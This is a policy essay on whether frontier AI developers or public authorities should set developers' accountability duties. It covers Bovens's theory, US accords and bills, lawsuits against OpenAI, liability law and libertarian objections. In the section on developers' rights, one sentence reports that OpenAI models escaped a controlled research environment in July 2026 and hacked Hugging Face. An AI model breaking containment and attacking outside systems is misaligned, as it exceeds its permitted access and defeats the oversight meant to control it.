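# Who should set the accountability obligations of developers of powerful AI: the developers or the public

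## What accountability means and who could set its terms

Someone is accountable when they must explain their conduct to someone else who can judge it and impose consequences. Political scientists developed this idea mainly for governments. It now also matters for frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, because their decisions can harm or govern people who never dealt with them. People disagree about what these companies should have to do, such as publishing test results, admitting outside testers or paying for damage, and about who gets to decide that. The companies could set the terms themselves, or a public authority could set terms that bind them whether or not they agree.

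Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it could help someone build a biological weapon. The company might retrain the model, sell it only to vetted customers, shelve it, or decide that the risk is small and release it anyway. It might warn the government or tell nobody. If the chief executive makes these decisions and explains them only to the board, the company answers only to itself, whereas it answers to someone outside if an official can demand the test results and forbid the release.

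### Bovens's definition

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower meaning, in which an actor must answer to a forum, which is a person or body. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result.

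Cases that look alike can differ under this definition. A company that posts its weapon finding on its website has not explained itself to any particular forum, and no reader can make it reply. A company that briefs an agency in private does have a forum, and the agency may ask hard questions, but if the answers can't lead to consequences, the company has only supplied information. A company is accountable to a regulator who can demand its test data, dispute its reading of them and hold back the model.

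Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition, and some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens held that consequences must be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them. He avoided the word "sanctions" because he wanted to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, and informal consequences such as a ruined public image. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI and says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. His historical model is Magna Carta, under which twenty-five barons formed the forum. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and a king who refused faced armed force.

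On voluntary promises the definition is less firm. Bovens allowed that an obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, and gave voluntary audits as an example. Yet he also required that the actor feel obliged to come forward, and not be free to offer whatever account it likes. A developer that promises an audit this year and can drop the promise next year sits awkwardly between those two statements. Bovens sorted such cases by where the obligation comes from:

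- Vertical accountability runs to a forum that can compel the actor, as a court can.
- Horizontal accountability runs to equals or to society at large, mostly out of a sense of moral duty.
- Diagonal accountability runs to an auditor or ombudsman who has little power to compel but reports to a minister or parliament that has more.

When an AI company hires an auditor who reports only to its board, no minister or parliament backs the report, so it has only the authority the board gives it.

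One company can also face several forums at once. Bovens listed political forums (such as voters and parliaments), courts, administrative inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups or the wider public. They apply different criteria, so they may reach different verdicts on the same conduct. A court could find that releasing the weapon-capable model broke no law, while other AI researchers thought it reckless. It can also be hard to tell who inside the company should answer for the decision, since testers, managers and directors all contributed to it. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself to account.

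Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, and his definition does not settle whether a private company owes anyone the same accountability. He wrote that accountability is meant to let citizens control those who govern them, keep power from concentrating, and give organisations the feedback they need to improve. These purposes can conflict. Bovens warned that overly strict democratic control may leave managers without initiative and agencies obsessed with rules. Requiring a developer to report every dangerous finding gives legislators more to judge by, but it also gives the developer's testers a reason to look less hard.

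### Responsibility, liability, transparency and trustworthiness

People often use other words, such as responsibility, to mean accountability. Responsibility is a duty, or the blame for failing in it, and a person has it whether or not anyone asks about it. An engineer who tests a model is responsible for testing it honestly even if nobody reads the results. Bovens (2007) pointed out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that several languages have a single word for both ideas, though Dutch has a pair that resembles the English one.

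Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. If someone uses the released model to kill, a court may order the company to compensate the families, but the company may also settle the claim without explaining anything. Transparency means that outsiders can see what the company did, for example by reading its full published test results. Bovens regarded openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum has to examine the information that is made public.

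Trustworthiness is a quality of the company itself, so a company can be trustworthy without being accountable. One that destroys a dangerous model and never mentions it may have deserved people's trust, but it answered to no one. Outsiders can seldom tell in advance which companies are trustworthy, which is a large part of the case for accountability.

Accountability is harder to distinguish from control. Control includes orders and permits issued before an act, while accountability in Bovens's sense examines conduct afterwards. If a model could help build a weapon, examining conduct afterwards may be too late, so the duties now under debate also apply beforehand. In that debate, an accountability obligation is a duty to disclose, to undergo testing or audit, to report incidents, to obey an order or to pay for harm. Some of these are control under Bovens's definition, but they also involve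 accountability when a developer must justify its test results to someone before it may release the model.

### Those who gave the power and those it affects

Requiring a company to be accountable does not settle whom it must answer to. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, describes two models of accountability based on different ideas of what makes power legitimate.

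In the delegation model, those who hold power answer to those who entrusted them with it. Their power is rightful because somebody consented to hand it over for a purpose, so they abuse it when they exceed their authority or betray that purpose. In the participation model, those who hold power answer to the people their actions affect. The argument for this model is that people should ideally decide for themselves, because nobody else knows and cares about their interests as well as they do. Because people also count equally, each person should have an equal say in any decision that has to be collective.

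Grant and Keohane use the World Bank to show how accountability by delegation differs from accountability by participation. The Bank is accountable by delegation to the governments that created and fund it, with the US Treasury prominent among them, and by participation to the poor people whose lives its policies change. The difference is hard to see inside a democracy, because voters both grant power and are subject to it.

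The two models make an AI company accountable to very different groups. Under the delegation model, it is accountable to its shareholders, whose capital the managers use, and more loosely to its customers, who entrust it with money and work and can take both elsewhere. The participation model, applied in full, makes it accountable to everyone exposed to what its AI system can do, which in the weapon case includes people on another continent who have never heard of the company. Grant and Keohane also count pressure from investors and consumers as a form of participation, but those groups have something to withdraw.

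Shareholders are a poor substitute for the people exposed to the risks. Grant and Keohane saw little reason to think that shareholders would object to conduct that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders. They also argued that accountability matters even where nobody has delegated power, since multinational firms gained much of their power without delegation. Some delegates have wide discretion. A trustee, such as a judge, is supposed to use independent judgement within the duties of an office. A developer that says it builds AI for the benefit of humanity, as OpenAI does, claims something like a trustee's role, but humanity did not appoint it and cannot remove it.

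A defender of the delegation model can reply that a public forum of some kind already exists. States charter companies, and Grant and Keohane accept that this puts firms under domestic supervision and courts. In the weapon case, the usefulness of that forum depends on whether any law covers the decision to release.

One difficulty with the participation model is deciding who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane observed that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys gasoline could claim a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The people subject to one country's laws form a fairly clear public, but there is no such public for the whole world, and a weapon built with a model's help could kill people anywhere. Even an excellent American regulator would ultimately answer to American voters, and democratic states tend to favour their own citizens over outsiders. In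 practice, the public that sets obligations for AI companies will be a national one, acting for many more people who have no vote in it. This weakens the claim that a public mandate gives everyone affected a say, though it doesn't make shareholders a better forum.

### The five powers

Setting the obligations involves five powers, which different bodies can hold. Four come from Grant and Keohane's account of accountability: standards, information, judgement and sanctions. The fifth is the ability to amend the arrangement. Each power corresponds to a decision in the weapon case.

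- Setting the standard: how much help with a weapon is too much?
- Obtaining the information: who runs the tests, or can demand the results?
- Judging compliance: who decides whether this model is over the limit?
- Imposing consequences: who can delay the release, fine the company or dismiss its managers?
- Changing the rules: who can move the limit next year, or abolish it?

The power to change the rules can cancel the other powers, because a strict limit hardly constrains a company that may rewrite it on the morning of a release. Access to information matters almost as much. An official who may block a model but sees only what the developer chooses to send can use that power only when the developer reveals the danger.

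Under self-governance, the developer, or developers together, hold all or most of the five powers. Under a public mandate, a public authority sets obligations that bind developers whether or not they consent. Two American arrangements from late 2026 lie near the opposite ends of this range. One is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with the White House in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board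 committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The other is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious federal bills on frontier AI.

| Power | White House accord | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Each company, for its own controls | The government |
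| Obtaining the information | The company's safety team and an auditor it hires | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| Judging compliance | A committee of the company's board | The government |
| Imposing consequences | The company; the pledges are voluntary | The Commerce Secretary, who could block a release, and courts, through liability |
| Changing the rules | The companies, in talks with the White House | Congress, and the regulator within limits that Congress sets |

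Other designs fall in between. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, Hashim and colleagues explain, private verification organisations licensed by the government would examine the models. The Act would set no binding federal safety standard, but the government could still block a dangerous model. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, also relies on such organisations but would require approval before any advanced model is released. A legislature could instead let each company write its own standard and punish it for violating that standard.

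"The industry should regulate itself" and "the government should regulate AI" are incomplete positions until their supporters say which powers they mean. For example, someone can consistently want developers to design the tests, because they know the models best, but not to judge the results.

### Which companies count as frontier developers

Six companies signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a reasonable list of large American developers, but signing an accord is not a legal test, and legislators need a criterion that a court can apply. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, they use proxies such as the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue or spending.

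California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, in the form the legislature passed in June 2025, instead set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing for training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

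Whoever sets the threshold for accountability duties decides which companies have any. Computing power is a convenient measure for duties that apply before release, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A financial threshold spares universities and small firms. Neither measures danger, and a model just below the limit may help someone build a weapon as much as one just above it. Better training methods also get more capability out of the same computing power, so a fixed computing threshold gradually misses models it was meant to cover.

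### The position in late 2026

By late 2026 the heads of the leading developers were publicly asking governments to set rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each called in writing for regulation of frontier models, though they differed on whether government alone should oversee them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) favours a federal framework that builds on state laws. President Trump opposed the push for more oversight and dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to Sloan and Jalonick (2026) in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. When the White House presented the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White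 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The federal review of models before release, which grew out of a June executive order, is also optional. In August the White House had no plans to publish how the review works, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls such a programme voluntary in name only, because the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic. As of early December none of the three federal bills had become law, and most measures in the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months.

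## Whether a developer can escape accountability altogether

No federal statute in the United States yet tells frontier developers how to test a model or when to hold one back. A common argument holds that these developers still cannot avoid all accountability, because courts, customers and the press will judge them whether they like it or not, and because anyone who endangers other people owes those people an explanation. If that is right, a developer that asks the government to leave it alone would still have to answer to someone else, even if the government agreed.

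*What is Accountable AI?*, an essay by a teacher at the Wharton business school, treats accountability broadly. It rejects the description of AI as a "wild west" because many existing laws apply, and it also counts companies' own rules, shared norms and personal values, including the "little voice in your head", as accountability. This breadth makes the claim that developers cannot escape accountability altogether easy to defend but not very informative. A chief executive may be troubled to learn that a model could help build a weapon, but a conscience is not a forum in Bovens's sense. The argument is more interesting when it concerns the law, social pressure or what people owe each other, and it is stronger for some of these than for others.

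### Courts without an AI statute

General laws apply to AI companies as they do to carmakers. Negligence law makes people pay for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care, if they owed the victim that care. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, and under strict liability they must pay even if they were careful. Consumer protection law forbids deceiving buyers, securities law forbids deceiving investors, and criminal law can punish those who recklessly cause a death. These laws stay in force unless a legislature exempts AI. Without AI-specific regulation, a judge or jury therefore decides what the developer should have done, usually after someone has been hurt.

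Regulators have already applied these laws to companies that use AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because it had used the technology so badly in trying to catch shoplifters. It is less certain whether these laws also cover companies that build AI models. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, concludes that developers and deployers should both be accountable, but says only that existing laws "may already" provide for it.

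Lawsuits are now testing whether AI developers can escape accountability altogether. In an early case, *Garcia v. Character AI*, the plaintiff alleged that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and that its maker had not installed adequate safeguards. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let the claims of negligence and failure to warn proceed and was cautious about treating the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. The two sides then agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the company had been negligent.

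The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who died by suicide claims wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports a main argument of the family's, that OpenAI could already stop dangerous conversations because it used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases of this kind, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). More have followed, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. On 1 December 2026 the families did not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

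Those cases mostly concern people who used ChatGPT themselves. The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are closer to the weapon case because the victims had no dealings with the company. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". In April, Michigan Public (2026) covered the first seven suits, which allege that OpenAI was negligent not to tell the police. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the later total at 37 claims. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. Its lawyers say that any case belongs in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026).

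A more basic dispute is whether a developer owes strangers any duty of care. In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but there are exceptions. California's best-known exception, from the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, requires a psychotherapist to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A court could extend that reasoning to a company whose staff have read the threats, or it could decide that a chatbot company is too different from a therapist. So the legal argument is right that a developer will have to appear before a judge, but the judge may rule that the developer had no duty to protect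 the victims.

State governments do not have to prove that kind of duty when they sue for deception. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, following one from Florida in June. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states' evidence includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Texas has also sued, naming Sam Altman personally (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). If the states win, consumer law will give voluntary promises some force, because breaking them could count as deception. It would also give developers a reason to promise less, since a company that says nothing about safety is harder to sue for deception.

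Courts can occasionally act before harm occurs. In April a woman told a San Francisco judge that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, and the judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She could sue because she knew who was threatening her and how. The future victims of a weapon built with a model's help don't know who will attack them or how, and may not know that the model exists.

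### Laws that would limit liability

Liability applies by default, but legislators can restrict it, and some have proposed doing so. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026 and backed by OpenAI, would shield frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". According to Quartz (2026), these include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop a biological or nuclear weapon. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

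Ordinary carelessness would no longer be enough to make the developer liable in the weapon case. A company that released the model after sloppy testing would owe the victims nothing, as long as it had published its reports and a court did not find the sloppiness reckless. Yet the family of one person killed by a chatbot's bad advice could still sue. Supporters of such shields can reply that firms may not build useful things if one rare event could ruin them. The United States accepted that reasoning for nuclear power in 1957, when it capped operators' liability, but it also arranged money for victims and licensed the reactors.

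Experts told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI-backed bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill that included incident reporting and liability for harm to children. In July, the Illinois governor signed a third bill, the AI safety law SB 315. It requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026).

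The White House has asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. The proposal would keep general state laws on fraud, consumers and children, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the possible result to the legal defences that protect gun manufacturers. The Tumbler Ridge suits are about this kind of unlawful use. A rule against state penalties might not stop victims from claiming damages, and Congress would have to settle that in the law's wording.

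Other members of Congress want more liability. Senators from both parties have called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A developer can lobby for an exemption from negligence law, but it cannot exempt itself, and legislators will decide whether to grant one.

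### Customers, investors and staff

People can also hurt a developer without going to court. Customers can leave, investors can withhold money, insurers can refuse coverage, employees can quit or talk to reporters, and newspapers can embarrass the company. A developer that depends on billions in outside capital and a small pool of skilled researchers cannot ignore them all. These groups can act within days, while a lawsuit takes years. Employees may know about a problem long before officials do, and the states' complaints against OpenAI draw on whistleblowers' disclosures.

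Each group, however, judges the company by its own interests. A customer who finds a model useful has little reason to cancel just because it endangered somebody else. Investors have legal protection when a company exaggerates its use of AI, but this protects their money and not the public's safety. Such exaggeration, known as "AI washing", led to enforcement actions in January 2025, according to Anderson Kill (2026). Some of this pressure makes things worse, since customers and investors also reward a company for releasing its next model early.

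Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, had none of these means of influence. She could not have cancelled her son's ChatGPT subscription, and she had no shares to sell. Her son beat and strangled her in August 2025, and her heirs allege that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Her estate sought to hold OpenAI accountable through a lawsuit.

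The Tumbler Ridge case suggests that employees can do little from inside a company. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, alleging that its leaders rejected an internal recommendation to alert the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If so, the staff had the information and judged it correctly but could not make the company act. They could have resigned or gone to the press, at some risk to themselves, but neither would have given the people of Tumbler Ridge a right to an answer from OpenAI.

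Social pressure also tends to produce consequences without any explanation. A company that loses a tenth of its customers may never learn why, and it does not have to justify its conduct to those who left, so this falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense.

### What a developer owes to those it puts at risk

The moral version is that the developer owes an account to the people it endangers, whether or not anyone can force it to give one. This is not a prediction about what will happen to the developer.

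The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the best-known argument of this kind in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could point out that your pain is bad, which would give anyone who could relieve it a reason to do so. Or you could demand that he get off, because it is your foot and he has no right to stand on it. The demand gives him a different sort of reason, one that depends on your authority to make it, and it makes him answerable to you if he ignores it. Darwall calls such reasons "second-personal", because one person addresses them to another, and he argues that all moral obligations involve them. On his view, someone under an obligation is subject to a demand that others have the standing to make, and is open to blame for ignoring it without an excuse.

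Applied to a developer, the argument has four steps:

1. Releasing a dangerous model exposes other people to a serious risk that they have not accepted.
2. Those people have the standing to demand that nobody do this to them without an adequate justification.
3. Someone who is subject to a legitimate demand is answerable to those who have the standing to make it.
4. Only they can waive the demand, just as only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it.

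Announcing that it answers to its board does not free a developer from accountability to the people its AI puts at risk. Those people hold the claim to that accountability, so the board cannot give it up on their behalf.

The second step is the easiest to attack, because everyone imposes small risks on others, and a driver does not owe every pedestrian an account of every trip. One reply is that drivers and pedestrians follow shared rules, most people benefit from cars, and drivers carry licences, whereas a developer that releases a model capable of helping with a weapon creates a much larger risk, and nobody imposes a similar risk on the developer in return. The reply seems right for catastrophic risks, but it implies that some risks are too small to create the duty, and philosophers disagree on where the line falls.

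A developer can also owe an account without giving one. In Darwall's theory, the typical responses to wrongdoing are blame, resentment and guilt, but a company may deserve all three and carry on as before. He also thinks all members of the moral community share the standing to hold wrongdoers to account, but billions of people cannot question a company one by one. Someone would have to do it for them, and who that should be does not follow from the moral argument.

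The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply a similar idea to companies. The political scientist John Ruggie led the work on them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They give states a duty to protect human rights and companies a separate responsibility to respect them. A company has this responsibility even if its government is unable or unwilling to fulfill its own duty, and the responsibility goes beyond obeying national law. A developer in a country with no AI statute would therefore still be responsible for respecting human rights.

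Under the Principles, a company should assess how its work might harm people's rights, consult those it might affect, act on what it finds, and tell outsiders how it is dealing with the problem. If the risks are severe, it should report formally, and if it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help put that right. In the weapon case, the developer would have to not only run a test and brief its directors but also show outsiders how it had weighed the danger to them.

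The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights create no new obligations in international law and leave legal liability to national law. A company that ignores them may face only criticism. The Principles advise governments to use a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures, and John Ruggie, who wrote them, did not offer them as a replacement for regulation.

### A firm can lose only what it has

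Even if the moral duty is hard to enforce, the threat of damages might make developers behave as though they took it seriously. A firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a financial reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this incentive fails when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay.

A court cannot collect more than a firm is worth. If a disaster would do more harm than that, the firm's expected liability is smaller than the expected harm. For example, if a firm worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $2 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $2 billion (0.1% of $2 trillion), but the firm's expected liability is only $100 million (0.1% of $100 billion), or 5% of the expected harm.

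Suppose a $500 million safety measure would halve the risk, preventing $1 billion of expected harm. The measure is well worth its cost, but under strict liability it would save the firm only $50 million in expected damages, so a firm that cares only about money would not pay for it. A negligence rule gives the firm a somewhat stronger incentive, because a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If courts required the measure, adopting it would spare the firm the full $100 million in expected damages. The firm would then pay for a measure costing $80 million, which it would not do under strict liability, but it still would not pay $500 million.

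The calculation leaves out that managers may also fear prison, disgrace, or dying in the disaster themselves. Richer firms also have more to lose, so a developer worth $1 trillion would face half of the expected harm instead of 5%. The problem hardly arises in most present lawsuits, because a company worth $100 billion can pay for a wrongful death in full. Damages may therefore push developers to protect vulnerable users but give them much less reason to prevent a catastrophe.

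The 5% figure assumes that the victims would win, but they would first have to prove that the model caused their injuries. Litigation Conferences' *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Update* (2025) predicts that causation will be hard to prove in the Adams case, even though there is a record of the son's conversations. After a biological attack, lawyers might have to show which model the attackers used and that the attackers could not have succeeded with textbooks instead. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points to the "problem of many hands": responsibility for a failure is hard to locate because a model's behaviour reflects the work of those who produced its data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles. The law can simplify this by treating the company as the responsible party, as the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does by treating AI systems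 as products and their providers as manufacturers. The victims must still show that the product caused their injuries. If those in the example had an even chance of doing that, the firm's expected liability would fall to $50 million, or 2.5% of the expected harm.

Damages also cannot help people who have already died. They ordinarily support the survivors and warn other firms, but a disaster that killed millions might leave no working court to award them and no firm to pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk, so the developer would pay for part of a possible catastrophe in advance. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and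 a jury can estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

### To whom, by what standard and when

A developer cannot avoid being judged by somebody unless a legislature exempts it. In the weapon case, without a new law, the company that released the model would answer immediately to its customers and investors, who would ask whether the product was useful and profitable. Years later, if a survivor could trace the weapon to the model, the company might also answer to a court, which would ask whether it had taken reasonable care. People who want a public mandate want an official to ask, before release, whether the model is safe enough. The dispute is about who should judge developers, by what standard and when, and either side is wrong to present it as a choice between accountability and none.

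The weaknesses of liability do not by themselves prove that a mandate is needed. Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compared liability and regulation on four grounds. Regulation has the advantage when injurers could not pay for the harm or might never be sued, and both conditions apply strongly to a catastrophe caused by AI. Liability has the advantage when firms understand the risks better than regulators do, and it is usually cheaper to run because courts act only after something goes wrong. A regulator that cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one might block useful products and still approve a dangerous one. Having no mandate is also risky, since a government without a suitable law may improvise when it becomes alarmed. Supporters of a mandate have to show that a public authority would judge developers better than courts and markets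 do, and that it has the right to bind them.

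## The claim that developers have a right to choose their own arrangements

An opponent of a mandate can deny that the public has any right to bind developers in advance. On this view, people who build AI are doing what free people do every day, which is to use what they own and deal with whoever wants to deal with them. The argument has four premises:

1. People may use their property, make contracts and join with others as they wish.
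2. A company is a group of people doing these things together, so it has the same freedom as they have.
3. The state may restrict that freedom only after showing that it harms others.
4. Nobody has shown that the way frontier developers work causes such harm.

Under this argument, developers may decide how and to whom they are accountable until someone shows that they have caused harm. They would still have to keep their contracts and pay for injuries that a court found they had caused. The argument rules out duties that apply before harm is shown, such as testing a model, publishing the results, admitting an auditor or waiting for permission. In the weapon case, the company could choose whom to tell about its finding, if anyone.

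The fourth premise has become harder to defend. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A defender can fairly answer that one incident justifies rules against that kind of incident, such as stricter isolation during tests, but not a general power over developers. The argument then depends on the other three premises.

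### Choices whose costs fall on others

The third premise resembles the harm principle, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. The principle most strongly protects choices whose harms fall on the person who makes them, but the worst harms from a company's decision to release a weapon-capable model would fall on strangers.

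Mill called trade "a social act" because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests, so he did not think his principle of liberty protected business in the way it protected private life. He favoured free trade because it produces better and cheaper goods. He also thought a definite risk of damage was enough to justify state intervention. Poison, for example, has innocent uses as well as murderous ones. Mill opposed banning it but would have let the state make sellers record who bought it, how much, when and for what purpose. Sellers would have to keep these records for the authorities even if no one had been poisoned.

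Mill also saw a danger in letting governments act in advance to prevent crime. Almost any freedom makes some crime easier, so a government with this power can find a pretext for restricting nearly anything. The harm principle therefore allows rules for AI developers, but a rule it allows may still be unwise.

A libertarian might reject Mill and start from property rights, as Robert Nozick did in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends "capitalist acts between consenting adults". But Nozick found risk awkward for his theory. Forbidding every risk imposed without consent would rule out driving, while allowing any risk as long as victims are paid afterwards would leave people in fear and some victims past compensating. He concluded that a community may forbid a risky activity if it compensates people whom the ban seriously disadvantages, such as an epileptic who may no longer drive.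 He meant this compensation for activities that most people are free to do and that matter in ordinary life, which do not include releasing a model that can help build a biological weapon.

Private arrangements work well when customers are the ones harmed by a bad product. Kun gives the example of companies that make networking equipment. No law has to force them to bring their products to an industry-funded laboratory in New Hampshire, because nobody will buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that doesn't work with other devices. But the future victims of a weapon can't protect themselves by refusing to buy it, and Kun thinks neither the market nor the law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

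### Property, contract and the corporation

A developer owns its computers and its trained models, and customers who dislike its terms can go elsewhere. These are good reasons for letting the developer and its customers settle most matters between themselves. But a contract binds only the people who make it, so terms of service cannot settle what a developer owes to someone who never accepted them.

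Developers can also appeal to property rights to justify secrecy. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued to block the law, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). On this argument, forced disclosure takes the company's property without payment, which the US Constitution forbids.

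The Supreme Court considered a similar claim in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides so that it could sell them. The Court agreed that trade secrets are property, but held that a company that submits data knowing the law allows disclosure cannot call the disclosure a taking. It could have a claim where the law had promised secrecy. By that reasoning, a developer has a weak claim over data it gathers today and perhaps a better one over data it gathered before California passed AB 2013 in September 2024. The law reaches back to systems released since January 2022. California answers that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

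The political theorist David Ciepley disputes the second premise, that a company is only a group of people using what is already theirs. In *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), he argues that corporations depend on public law for the features that set them apart. People who pool their property in a business without incorporating form a partnership, whose creditors can usually pursue the partners for its debts. A corporation is a separate legal person that owns the assets itself and can outlive its founders, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Ciepley argues that the founders could not create all these features by private agreement, because some of them bind outsiders who have not agreed to them.

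Limited liability is the most important of these features here. In the earlier example, a firm worth $100 billion risked causing $2 trillion in harm. After such a disaster, the shareholders would lose their shares but keep their houses and other investments, and $1.9 trillion of the harm would go uncompensated. A bank that lends to the firm can charge more interest to cover this risk, but the victims had no way to charge for it. If the public grants shareholders this protection, it can reasonably ask for something in return, such as insurance or safety tests.

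Defenders of corporate freedom have two good replies. The first is that creating a legal form does not entitle the state to control everything people do with it. The law defines marriage, yet nobody infers that officials may decide what spouses say to each other. The second is that American courts often forbid governments to make people give up constitutional rights in exchange for a benefit. So Ciepley's argument shows that developers cannot treat incorporation as a purely private act, but it does not establish what legislators should require. Its importance is also limited, because founders who gave up limited liability and ran the developer as a partnership would still be putting strangers at risk.

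### Freedom of speech

Developers have a more promising legal argument under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, because courts require special justification from a government that restricts speech or forces people to speak. They can make this argument about a model's code, its output and the reports that a law requires them to publish.

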